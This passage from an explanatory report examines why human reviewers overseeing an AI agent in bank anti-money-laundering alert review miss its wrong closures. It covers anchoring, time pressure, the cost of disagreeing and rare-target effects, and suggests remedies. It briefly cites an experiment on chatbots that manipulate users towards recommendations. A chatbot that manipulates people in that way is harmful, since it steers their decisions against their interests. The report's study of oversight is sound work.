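*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) first showed the analysts only the payment data, then added the score, and finally added an explanation listing the six facts that had moved the score most. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same set of payments, reshuffled so that each analyst saw only ones that were new to them. In the first study, half of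 the payments were fraudulent. The second kept the real rate of 15 percent and let analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work.

| What analysts saw | Correct decisions, 2021 | Correct decisions, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Payments escalated, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
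| Data, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 2.6–3.2% |

In the 2021 test, the score made analysts about 15 seconds faster but lowered their accuracy to hardly better than a coin toss. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence, because a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in 12 even if the score had no effect. The three analysts also agreed with one another less often once they saw the score, on 63 percent of shared cases instead of 77. Copying the score would have made them agree more often, so copying alone does not explain their decisions, though the researchers warn that few cases were shared.

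Accuracy rose by almost six points in the 2022 result, mainly because the analysts blocked fewer honest customers. This seems to reverse the earlier result, but the analysts caught about half of the frauds with or without the score. With a fraud rate of 15 percent, an analyst who approved every payment without reading it would be right 85 percent of the time and would beat all the results in the table.

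The last two columns therefore matter most to a team that reviews alerts. When the analysts could see the score, they escalated less than half as many payments and said they were sure of their decision 24 percent of the time instead of 12, but they caught no more fraud. A money-laundering reviewer who reacted the same way would close more alerts and feel more confident about closing them. The share of harmless alerts is even higher in money-laundering review, so the team's accuracy would look excellent.

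Explanations made the analysts more confident still, and they said they were sure in 27 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the explanation method. Their performance did not improve on any of the researchers' measures, and they took longer. The fall in the share of frauds caught, from about 49 to about 40 percent, is not statistically significant. Each part of the test included only about 75 frauds, so the difference is seven or eight payments.

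Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried explanations that listed random facts, and others that listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp. The analysts noticed something was wrong and rated the information much poorer. But they did about as well as with the genuine explanations, and they didn't escalate more payments.

Neither test used deliberately wrong scores, so neither can show how often reviewers overturn a wrong score. The analysts also always saw the bare data first and the explanations last, so practice may account for part of their greater speed and confidence.

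### Bank staff who often ignored the advice

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment with 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier solved sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

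A third of the participants chose without AI, and the others saw a grade for each applicant from one of two AI systems. One system used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the other ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the first that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the advice surprisingly little. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by following either system. The researchers concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

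The discriminatory system still changed the result. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the system that ignored gender, they showed no preference, and with the one that favoured men, they favoured men too. Advice that people mostly disregard can still change enough close decisions to alter the overall pattern, as long as it always pushes in the same direction.

The same could happen with alerts. If an agent were slightly too lenient towards cash-heavy businesses, reviewers might overrule it every day for all sorts of reasons and still close more alerts on cafés and car washes than they would have without it. Frequent overrides don't prove good judgment either. In this experiment, participants overrode the AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred.

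EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, stresses that participants were just as likely to follow a system designed to be fair as one that was not. That is true, but a reader could take it to mean that participants followed both systems without question.

People who work in banks seem more worried about too much trust in AI than too little. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to the safety of their AI. According to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34 percent chose automation bias, more than chose badly aligned incentives (27 percent), a lack of skills (21 percent) or staff using AI without permission (17 percent). Respondents had to pick one risk from a list, and the survey measured their opinions, not how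 often reviewers in their banks approved something that was wrong.

### How a finished file steers the reviewer

A verdict can influence reviewers who have no intention of deferring to it. One way is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Researchers measure it by how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

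The weight a person gives to advice runs from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. A pathologist who first estimates 20 percent tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In the pathology experiment, the average weight was 0.51 on a slightly adjusted version of this scale, so the experts weighted the AI's estimate about as heavily as their own earlier one.

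Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats moving halfway towards someone else's estimate as roughly the rational response to independent, well-meant advice, though people typically move only about 30 percent of the way. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when those were poor. They moved less in those cases, so they probably sensed that something was wrong, but they did not manage to disregard the estimates.

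In alert review, even a moderate pull can reverse a decision. Suppose a reviewer working alone would put the chance that the café's owner is avoiding the reporting rule at 60 percent, and escalates anything above 50. The agent's file puts it at 10 percent. A reviewer who gives both estimates equal weight gets 35 percent and closes the alert. If the reviewer had started at 95 percent, the same weighting would have given 52.5 percent, and the alert would still go to Level 2. Anchoring therefore does the most damage in cases a careful reviewer would find close, where the reviewer can examine the records properly and still sign off on the wrong outcome.

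Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and that those who felt most confident with it relied on it more. If a manager asks reviewers whether they are sure of their decisions, the reviewers who sound most certain may therefore be the ones checking least.

The choice of evidence can also steer a reviewer. A file that supports closing the café's alert might record that the business has banked with the branch for nine years, that its takings rise every summer and that nobody has ever filed a report on it. A file that supports escalation might record that all four deposits were between $8,900 and $9,600, that the owner made them at three different branches and that card payments did not rise in the same weeks. Every statement in both files could be true, so a reviewer who checked each link in the first file would have no particular reason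 to ask about branches or card payments.

None of the experiments tested this directly, though some of their results suggest it. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that explanations helped them see where to focus, and suggested redesigning the screen around them so that they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. That would save time on most payments, but an analyst who reads only the highlighted parts relies on the software to have highlighted the right ones. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), which reviews studies on AI advice, describes people doing this when they tire of searching through text or images.

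Good writing may add to the problem. When a human analyst wrote up a case, a clear and well-organised account was some evidence that the analyst had understood it. A language model writes just as clearly when it has misunderstood the case. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, argues that experts judge work quickly by its structure, professional tone and apparent plausibility of its conclusion, and stop looking once these match what they expect. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told the same publication that AI output is now so good that it seems to understand things better than people do, and that he can see how people skip checking it.

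These are reasonable suspicions, but the experiments on doctors and fraud analysts used ratings, marks on images and scores, not pages of fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. A bank could test it fairly cheaply by giving one group of reviewers the agent's full narrative and another group the same facts and verdict as a plain list.

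### Whether expertise protects a reviewer

Experienced investigators may notice when a verdict is wrong. The best evidence for this comes from Ziadeh and Knoche, who compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Most of the nine that did used either online workers paid by the task or experts doing something unrelated to their work. Three of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias than the others.

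Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants in such experiments had no reason to care. An online worker who judges whether a stranger will commit another crime earns more by finishing quickly and loses nothing by being wrong. If they are right, experiments on the general public exaggerate what would happen in a bank. However, the sample is small and the survey's counts are inconsistent. Its list of nine studies names one twice, and its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

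The medical experiments fit this view only in part. In the pathology study, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. The difference between the least and most experienced experts would be 0.18, against an average of about 0.5, so experience reduced reliance but did not eliminate it. Very experienced readers of brain scans did not change their ratings at all, but very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestions were wrong. These radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, though they knew that no patient depended on the answer.

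The kind of error may explain some of the difference. On the brain scans, the AI had marked a particular spot, which an expert could examine and recognise as a harmless feature. The mammogram readers had to choose a category for the whole image, which leaves more room for doubt. An agent that wrongly recommends escalation is like the brain-scan AI, because it identifies a suspicious payment that an investigator can examine and dismiss. When an agent wrongly recommends closure, there is often nothing to examine, because the agent found nothing suspicious. Experienced reviewers may therefore be much better at rejecting needless escalations than at catching wrong closures.

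Ziadeh and Knoche also argue that people rely more on AI when a task is uncertain and the data incomplete. Alert review is usually like that, because the reviewer has to use records that leave out most of a customer's life to work out why the customer moved money. Reviewers need little advice on obvious cases, such as a payment to a sanctioned company or an alert triggered by a pensioner selling a house.

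Experience also means less in a job where people rarely learn whether they were right. A radiologist may find out from a biopsy that a mammogram did show cancer, but a reviewer seldom hears about a closed alert again. Ten years of reviewing alerts can therefore make someone fast and confident without making them much more accurate. The Joint Research Centre's participants similarly complained in follow-up interviews that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

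### When following the agent is the better choice

None of these experiments tested people who review money-laundering alerts, and none used an agent that writes a whole case file. The medical studies presented wrong advice far more often than a good agent would. In the mammogram test, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, compared with one in 225 of the hypothetical agent's recommended closures. People who see errors so rarely may well become less watchful, so the experiments could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it. A bank therefore has to measure its own reviewers' overturning rate instead of using one from these experiments.

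It also has to compare the harm with the benefit of good advice, which can be large. The hypothetical agent finds 36 of the 40 alerts a day that deserve escalation. Suppose reviewers working alone would find 70 percent of them, as in the test described earlier, or 28 a day. A team that signed everything unread would then send eight more of the right cases to Level 2 each day than a team that worked carefully but ignored the agent. Telling reviewers to distrust the agent in general would therefore make the bank worse at finding the cases that deserve escalation.

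The reviewers are there to catch the four cases a day that the agent misses. If they caught 70 percent of those as well, they would add 2.8 cases a day to the agent's 36. If seeing the agent's verdict lowers their catch rate to 45 percent, they add 1.8. On these assumptions, the bank misses one more case a day, or 250 a year, because the verdict influences the reviewers, even though every reviewer opens the evidence and tries to judge it fairly.

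Seventy percent is probably too optimistic for those four cases. The agent and the reviewers work from the same records, so reviewers will often struggle to find what the agent misses. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews trusted AI to analyse data but thought they were better at judging an applicant's particular circumstances, which suggests people might still have an advantage there. For example, a reviewer may know that the café's street was closed for roadworks all July. No bank record mentions the closure, but it makes a record month for cash hard to believe.

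## Time limits and the extra work of disagreeing

A reviewer who knows that roadworks closed the café's street all July still has to decide whether to act on that knowledge. Signing off on the agent's decision to close the alert takes one click, while refusing means looking for more evidence, writing up the case for escalation and perhaps answering a supervisor's questions as other alerts wait.

A case target could therefore increase agreement with the agent, either by leaving reviewers too little time to notice a wrong verdict or by discouraging them from pursuing a doubt they already have. Allowing more time per alert should help reviewers notice errors, but it may do less for a reviewer who has noticed one and would fall behind on the target by following it up.

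### Experiments with a countdown

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. According to Rosbach and colleagues, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) ran two versions of a test and found that the result can depend on the test's setup, as they report in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played doctors who used a list of rules to find the best medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, and otherwise a wrong or second-best one. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of these poor recommendations that participants accepted. To create time pressure,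 they showed a 60-second countdown for each alien, though participants could continue after it ran out.

In the first version, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between having a timer and not having one. Those who saw the AI's advice from the start accepted 51 percent of its poor recommendations without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who began without a timer sped up once they had one, and stayed faster after it disappeared. This made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare, so in the second version each of 316 people worked either with the timer throughout or without it. There, the timer significantly increased overreliance among those who saw the recommendation from the start.

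Because of this carry-over, reviewers who have learned to finish an alert in 4.2 minutes may keep doing so after a bank relaxes its case target. A bank that tries out an agent without a target may also learn little about which reviewers will rely on it too heavily once there is one. Participants' reliance on the AI in a timed first block predicted who would rely on it most in later blocks, but reliance in an untimed first block did not. This evidence is weak because the untimed group had only 41 people.

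The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment abandoned a right judgment for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the ten-second countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition. But under the countdown they gave the AI's estimate more weight (0.54 instead of 0.48), and when they made an error by following it, they missed the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. Relying on the AI also had a benefit, since the countdown made the pathologists' unaided estimates significantly less accurate but had little effect on the estimates they made with the AI's help.

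In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found instead that people followed the AI less when they had less time to consider its suggestion. Participants first answered alone, then saw the suggestion and gave a final answer. The effect of hurrying their first look at the problem varied with the task.

These results fit together if hurried people tend to keep the first answer they have. Swaroop and colleagues cite research finding that anchoring is stronger when time is short, because people sooner stop adjusting their initial answer. That answer was the person's own in Cao and colleagues' experiment, while the AI's answer was on screen from the start in the tests where time pressure increased reliance. This explanation is tentative, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how they measured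 reliance. If it is right, a tight case target would make reviewers more likely to accept the agent's verdict when the review opens with it.

A case target also differs from a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real clinic comes from the number of cases, not from a time limit on each one. The same is true for alert reviewers, who can spend 20 minutes on one alert if they hurry through others, so it matters a lot which checks they think are worth the time.

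### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied how people make that choice in five experiments with 731 participants in total. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

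In small and medium mazes, people who saw the route accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw only the AI's answer. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard and tracing the route was much easier, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, apparently because it took too much effort to follow. When the researchers turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

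Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. This is fairly encouraging for alert review, where investigating from scratch is slow but a linked file makes some checks quick. The finding also suggests that a table comparing this July's deposits with last July's would help more than a paragraph describing them.

The comparison with mazes does not hold for missing evidence, however. Anyone who traced a wrong route far enough would reach a wall, but a reviewer who followed every link in the café's file would not find an account that the agent left out. If the links are easy to follow, reviewers could even spend their limited time on them instead of on the search that would reveal the omission.

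### The cost of correcting

Even after finding an error, a person has to decide whether to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors in some of them. All participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect", which made disagreeing more work than agreeing.

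The people with the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. This difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to disagree, whether or not they had good reason to.

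Beck and colleagues describe the tendency as weak. The extra work was also slight, since participants typically only had to copy a number from a table. Nobody can calculate from this what effect half an hour of extra work would have, and the participants were online workers, not bank investigators. The researchers ask whether loan officers would behave the same way when rejecting an AI's recommendation requires more documentation, but leave the question open.

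The effect on accuracy would also look different in a bank. Four of the seven figures on which the researchers judged each participant were wrong, compared with four of the 900 closures that the hypothetical agent recommends each day. Suppose that extra work made the hypothetical reviewers disagree half as often, with right and wrong verdicts alike:

| | Disagreeing takes one click | Disagreeing takes extra work |
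|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures overturned | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Right closures overturned | 18 of 896 | 9 of 896 |
| Correct outcomes among all 900 | 97.8% | 98.7% |

The team would catch half as many of the agent's errors, but its accuracy would go up. A manager who saw only the higher accuracy and fewer needless escalations would probably think the review had improved.

Money might offset the extra effort, but the evidence is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate tenth of participants a 75 pence bonus, which made no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they earned 50 cents for each maze they answered correctly instead of one cent. A sure payment for every right answer may motivate people more than a small chance of a bonus. Neither scheme would be easy to copy in alert review, because the bank rarely knows which closures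 were right. It may be tempted to reward the number of closures instead, because it can count them.

### What one disagreement costs a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer on the hypothetical team doubts a recommended closure and escalates the alert. The reviewer spends 30 minutes searching for other accounts, recording what turns up, writing the case and answering the supervisor. The case target allows 4.2 minutes per alert, so one escalation takes as long as about seven alerts.

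If the reviewer keeps to the usual pace for the rest of the day, they finish about 94 alerts instead of 100. An appraisal that counts only closures makes the day look slightly worse, because it also leaves out the escalated alert. The reviewer closes about 84 alerts, against 90 for a colleague who signed every verdict unread. To finish all 100, the reviewer would have to take 16 seconds from each of the other alerts, or 48 seconds from each after three such escalations.

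Many doubts also prove unfounded. If one escalation in five is justified, a reviewer spends two and a half hours for each error caught, which is enough time to review 36 alerts. Signing takes no extra time, and hardly anyone will find out if the closure is wrong. A reviewer who would otherwise escalate anything that seems more likely than not to be suspicious may start to wait until they are almost sure. Much of what they could find in the records would then no longer change the outcome.

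More staff would reduce this pressure but not remove it. With 20 reviewers and 8.4 minutes per alert, a 30-minute escalation would still take as long as reviewing between three and four alerts.

Counting closures also affects the alerts that the agent recommends escalating. A reviewer who closes one of these instead adds to their count, and late in the day that may be the easiest way to catch up. The agent correctly recommends 36 escalations a day. If reviewers wrongly closed five of them, the bank would miss more real cases than it does through the agent's four wrong closures.

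The extra work looks quite different to the bank. If each of the ten reviewers pursued one doubt a day, they would spend a total of 300 minutes, less than one person's working day. If one doubt in five were justified, they would catch two of the four wrong closures. Most of the extra work would fall to Level 2, which would receive ten more cases on top of about 100. Those ten would take 20 to 80 hours to investigate, at two to eight hours each, and eight of them would be harmless. A manager could reasonably decide that two catches a day aren't worth that much investigation, but a bank that relies on a closure count makes that decision without anyone having to discuss it.

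### Making the two outcomes cost the same

The most direct remedy is a time credit, where the bank takes seven alerts off the reviewer's target for the day for each escalation against the agent's advice. None of the experiments described above gave people extra time for disagreeing, so they offer no direct evidence on how well this would work.

Reviewers could exploit a time credit for escalations. Someone who writes up an escalation in ten minutes and receives credit for 30 gains enough time for nearly five more alerts. A reviewer who has fallen behind could escalate a few borderline cases and leave Level 2 to sort them out. The bank can limit this by giving credit only when the reviewer names a record they checked or a question left unanswered in the agent's file. It should not withdraw the credit whenever Level 2 finds nothing, because reviewers would then risk losing time whenever they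 disagreed.

Another option is to require the same documentation for agreeing and disagreeing. Beck and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, because half of the participants could reject a figure with a single click. Those participants caught more errors than the others but also raised more false alarms. The researchers suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects. In a bank, a reviewer could reject the AI's verdict with a click and one sentence, and a colleague with time set aside for it would gather the evidence and write the case. Reviewers could abuse this arrangement by rejecting any alert that looks tedious.

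A bank could instead make agreeing take more work by requiring a written reason for every closure. At two minutes each, writing reasons for 900 closures a day would take 30 hours, the work of more than four extra reviewers. Reviewers could also meet the requirement without thinking by pasting in the agent's own explanation.

An experiment on manipulative chatbots gives some reason to doubt that more writing helps by itself. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested 150 people. Those who received no warnings followed 72 percent of the recommendations that a chatbot was steering them towards. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54 percent. When the warnings also required a written response, the figure was 63 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the others. The groups were small, so the experiment can't rule out a modest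 benefit, but only the warning without a written response had a clear effect.

Supervisors can narrow the difference in effort between refusing and signing a verdict without adding much paperwork. If they question reviewers only about refused verdicts, reviewers can avoid questions by signing. A supervisor who asks about ten refusals in a week could also ask about ten signed closures. The questions would need to concern the particular customer, because reviewers might otherwise prepare stock answers.

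The bank can also leave closure counts out of individual appraisals, while still counting closures for the whole team to plan staffing. Reviewers would then have one less reason to sign doubtful verdicts. But a reviewer who simply works slowly would also face less pressure, and colleagues who pick up the extra alerts may start keeping count themselves. A manager who watches each person's queue on a screen can bring the old target back without writing it down. Rewarding disagreements instead would be no better, because reviewers could raise their numbers by refusing harmless closures.

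The published experiments leave much open, so a bank would do well to run its own. It could give five randomly chosen reviewers the time credit, keep the old rules for the other five, and compare how many of each group's disagreements Level 2 upholds. In 20 working days, each group would receive about 40 wrong closures. If the credit raised the catch rate from a quarter to a half, Level 2 would uphold 20 disagreements from the group with the credit and ten from the other, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. After three months the counts would be 60 and 30, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. The groups should not swap rules halfway through, because reviewers used to hurrying might keep hurrying after they received the credit.

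## Finding rare cases in a long queue

On the hypothetical team, the agent recommends 900 closures each day and only four are wrong, so most give a reviewer nothing to doubt. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. Experiments with baggage screeners and flight simulators help explain why, although reading a case file differs from both tasks.

### How rare the cases and the errors are

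Few alerts concern a customer the bank should report, and few of the agent's recommended closures are wrong.

The fullest public count of reportable alerts comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or roughly one SAR for every 25 alerts. The ratio is approximate because one SAR can draw on several alerts and some SARs begin with a tip from branch staff. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4 percent of SARs. If that rate held everywhere, about one alert in 625 would lead to follow-up by law enforcement.

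Newer figures count reports or working hours, but not alerts. US financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* reports that banks in a survey from the same year spent an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, about ten times FinCEN's estimate. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) calculated this average by dividing all the hours of SAR-related staff by the number of SARs they filed, so it includes time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR. At 25 alerts per SAR, the average would be about 51 minutes per alert, including time spent on full investigations.

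A filed SAR doesn't prove that the alert deserved one. Court (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, told Congress on behalf of the large banks that penalties for omissions push them to file many reports of little value. If so, fewer than 4 percent of alerts may deserve a report. But a count of SARs also leaves out cases that banks wrongly closed.

The hypothetical team's 40 suspicious alerts in 1,000 match the 2017 ratio, though not every escalation ends in a SAR. Four of the agent's 900 recommended closures are wrong, a rate one-ninth as high. Each reviewer sees a wrong closure about every two and a half working days, or every five at the slower target of 50 alerts a day. Any particular kind of error is rarer still. If one wrong closure in 20 involves false invoices, a reviewer working at the faster pace will see about five of these among 22,500 closures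 in a year.

Each reviewer gets about ten recommended escalations a day, and about six are needless. That is 16 needless escalations for every wrong closure, so a reviewer who learns from experience will probably conclude that the agent is too suspicious. This is true of the agent's errors as a whole, but believing it makes the reviewer less likely to question a closure.

### Attention during a long watch

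In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a moving pointer for an occasional irregular jump. People get worse at such tasks over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that it often appears after 15 to 20 minutes. People then detect fewer signals, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly. Some researchers think the effort uses up a limited mental resource, and others think monotony lets attention wander. A manager who accepts the first explanation would offer rest, and one who accepts the second would vary the work.

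The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images of baggage for only 20 minutes at a time, probably because of this research. Buser tested this limit. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour, and their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline. Buser then followed screeners at an international airport for four months, with sessions of up to 60 minutes. The share of test threats they found fell over a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute.

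Buser also describes an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), who found a drop of two percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes, again only under a high workload. They defined a high workload as more than 5.4 images a minute, or about one every 11 seconds. Alert reviewers work much more slowly than that, so the figure is little help in estimating their limit. But both airport studies suggest that a manager worried about tired reviewers should look at the case target before the shift length.

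### Why people miss rare targets

People miss rare targets even when they are not tired. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools among other objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In 2007, Wolfe and other researchers repeated the test with realistic X-ray images of baggage, and the miss rate rose from 20 percent when half of the bags contained a target to 46 percent when one in 50 did.

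Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that professional training does not remove it.

The effect seems to depend on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on how often there is any target at all. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a mobile game about baggage screening. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the very rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, the hypothetical agent's wrong closures, at 0.44 percent of the total, fall between these two groups, and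 a particular kind of wrong closure could easily be as rare as the items that players usually missed.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. In alert review, the equivalent would be opening fewer records. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times may also miss targets because they start to give that answer too quickly, out of habit. A bank could deal with such slips cheaply by letting reviewers reopen their own closures until the end of the day.

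### Failing to see a difference and demanding more evidence

A reviewer can look at all the right records and still miss a case that was wrongly closed. The records may look no different from an honest customer's, or the reviewer may notice something odd and decide it isn't enough to act on. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two causes. Sensitivity is a person's ability to tell suspicious cases from honest ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before calling a case suspicious.

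In Buser's laboratory test, the screeners found fewer threats when one bag in eight contained a threat than when one in two did, but they also raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that they needed stronger evidence before flagging a bag, because screeners who had become worse at telling bags with threats from bags without them would not normally raise fewer false alarms.

Being stricter is partly sensible. If nearly every closure is right, an oddity in the file is more likely to have an innocent explanation. The theory includes a formula for the criterion that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest, assuming that correct decisions cost nothing:

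required evidence ratio = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a needless escalation ÷ cost of a missed case)

Here p is the base rate, the share of recommended closures that are wrong. The evidence ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among wrong closures than among right ones. If 9 percent of wrong closures involve cash deposits at three different branches, like the café's, and 2 percent of right closures do, the evidence ratio is 4.5.

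On the hypothetical team, p is 4 in 900, so there are 224 right closures for every wrong one. If a missed case costs the bank 50 times as much as a needless escalation, the required ratio is 224 ÷ 50, or about 4.5. The café's deposits would be just enough to justify escalating. With these costs, the reviewer should escalate once the chance that the closure is wrong exceeds about 2 percent.

A reviewer who worked through all 1,000 alerts without an agent would see only 24 harmless alerts for each suspicious one. With the same costs, the required ratio would be about 0.5, so the reviewer should escalate even when the evidence points slightly towards innocence. Reviewers can therefore reasonably demand more evidence to overturn the agent's closure than to escalate an alert that nobody has looked at yet.

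Much depends on how serious the reviewer thinks a miss is. The reviewers in the table all have the same sensitivity, meaning that a wrong closure looks on average two standard deviations more suspicious to them than a right one.

| Cost of a miss, in needless escalations | Evidence ratio required | Wrong closures caught, of 4 | Right closures escalated, of 896 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
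| 50 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 36 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 3.7 | 246 |

A reviewer who treats a missed case and a needless escalation as equally bad will overturn almost nothing, however skilled they are. Reviewers also have good reason to overturn so little if an escalation takes them half an hour and nobody ever learns about a miss. The bank can change this by making it easier to disagree and by telling reviewers how many needless escalations it will accept for each case caught. That number has to be realistic, because 36 extra cases a day, at two to eight hours each, would add 72 to 288 hours of daily work for Level 2 investigators.

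If sensitivity were low, with wrong closures looking only one standard deviation more suspicious than right ones, reviewers would have to escalate about 203 right closures a day to catch the same 2.4 wrong ones. Encouraging them to escalate more would mostly overload Level 2. They would instead need better records, more training or more time with the evidence.

The table assumes that wrong closures vary as much in appearance as right ones. For baggage, Buser found that harmless bags varied only about two-thirds as much as bags with threats. If researchers ignore this difference and use the standard formula for sensitivity, screeners appear to get better at distinguishing threats from harmless bags as threats become rarer, which Buser considers implausible. A bank that calculates its reviewers' sensitivity could make the same mistake.

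Rewards can also shift what people look for. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others than when all earned the same. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect. A bank that tells reviewers how much a missed case matters should therefore expect to remove only part of the prevalence effect.

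### When the agent is almost always right

People may also watch a machine less closely when its reliability never changes. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation. An automatic system corrected instrument faults, and participants had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught substantially fewer of the missed faults than the others did.

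*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be an early version of the experiment, with 24 people. The system corrected either 14 or nine of every 16 faults, or alternated between the two rates. People with the alternating system were soon catching over 80 percent of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among people whose system had a constant rate. The researchers were surprised that detection did not differ significantly between the two constant rates, but with so few people they could easily have missed a real difference.

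These results show that consistency can make people less watchful, but not that people oversee a better machine less well than a worse one. Other sources provide evidence for that second claim. Romeo and Conti report that higher accuracy can strengthen people's trust and so make automation bias more likely, and the prevalence effect suggests that people will miss a larger share of a machine's errors as these become rarer. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, quoted by American Banker, expects the same of bank staff who check an agent every day and find nothing wrong.

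A better agent could therefore lower the catch rate. The bank might still miss fewer cases in total, because there would be fewer errors to catch:

| Agent | Wrong closures a day | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present agent | 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Slightly better agent | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
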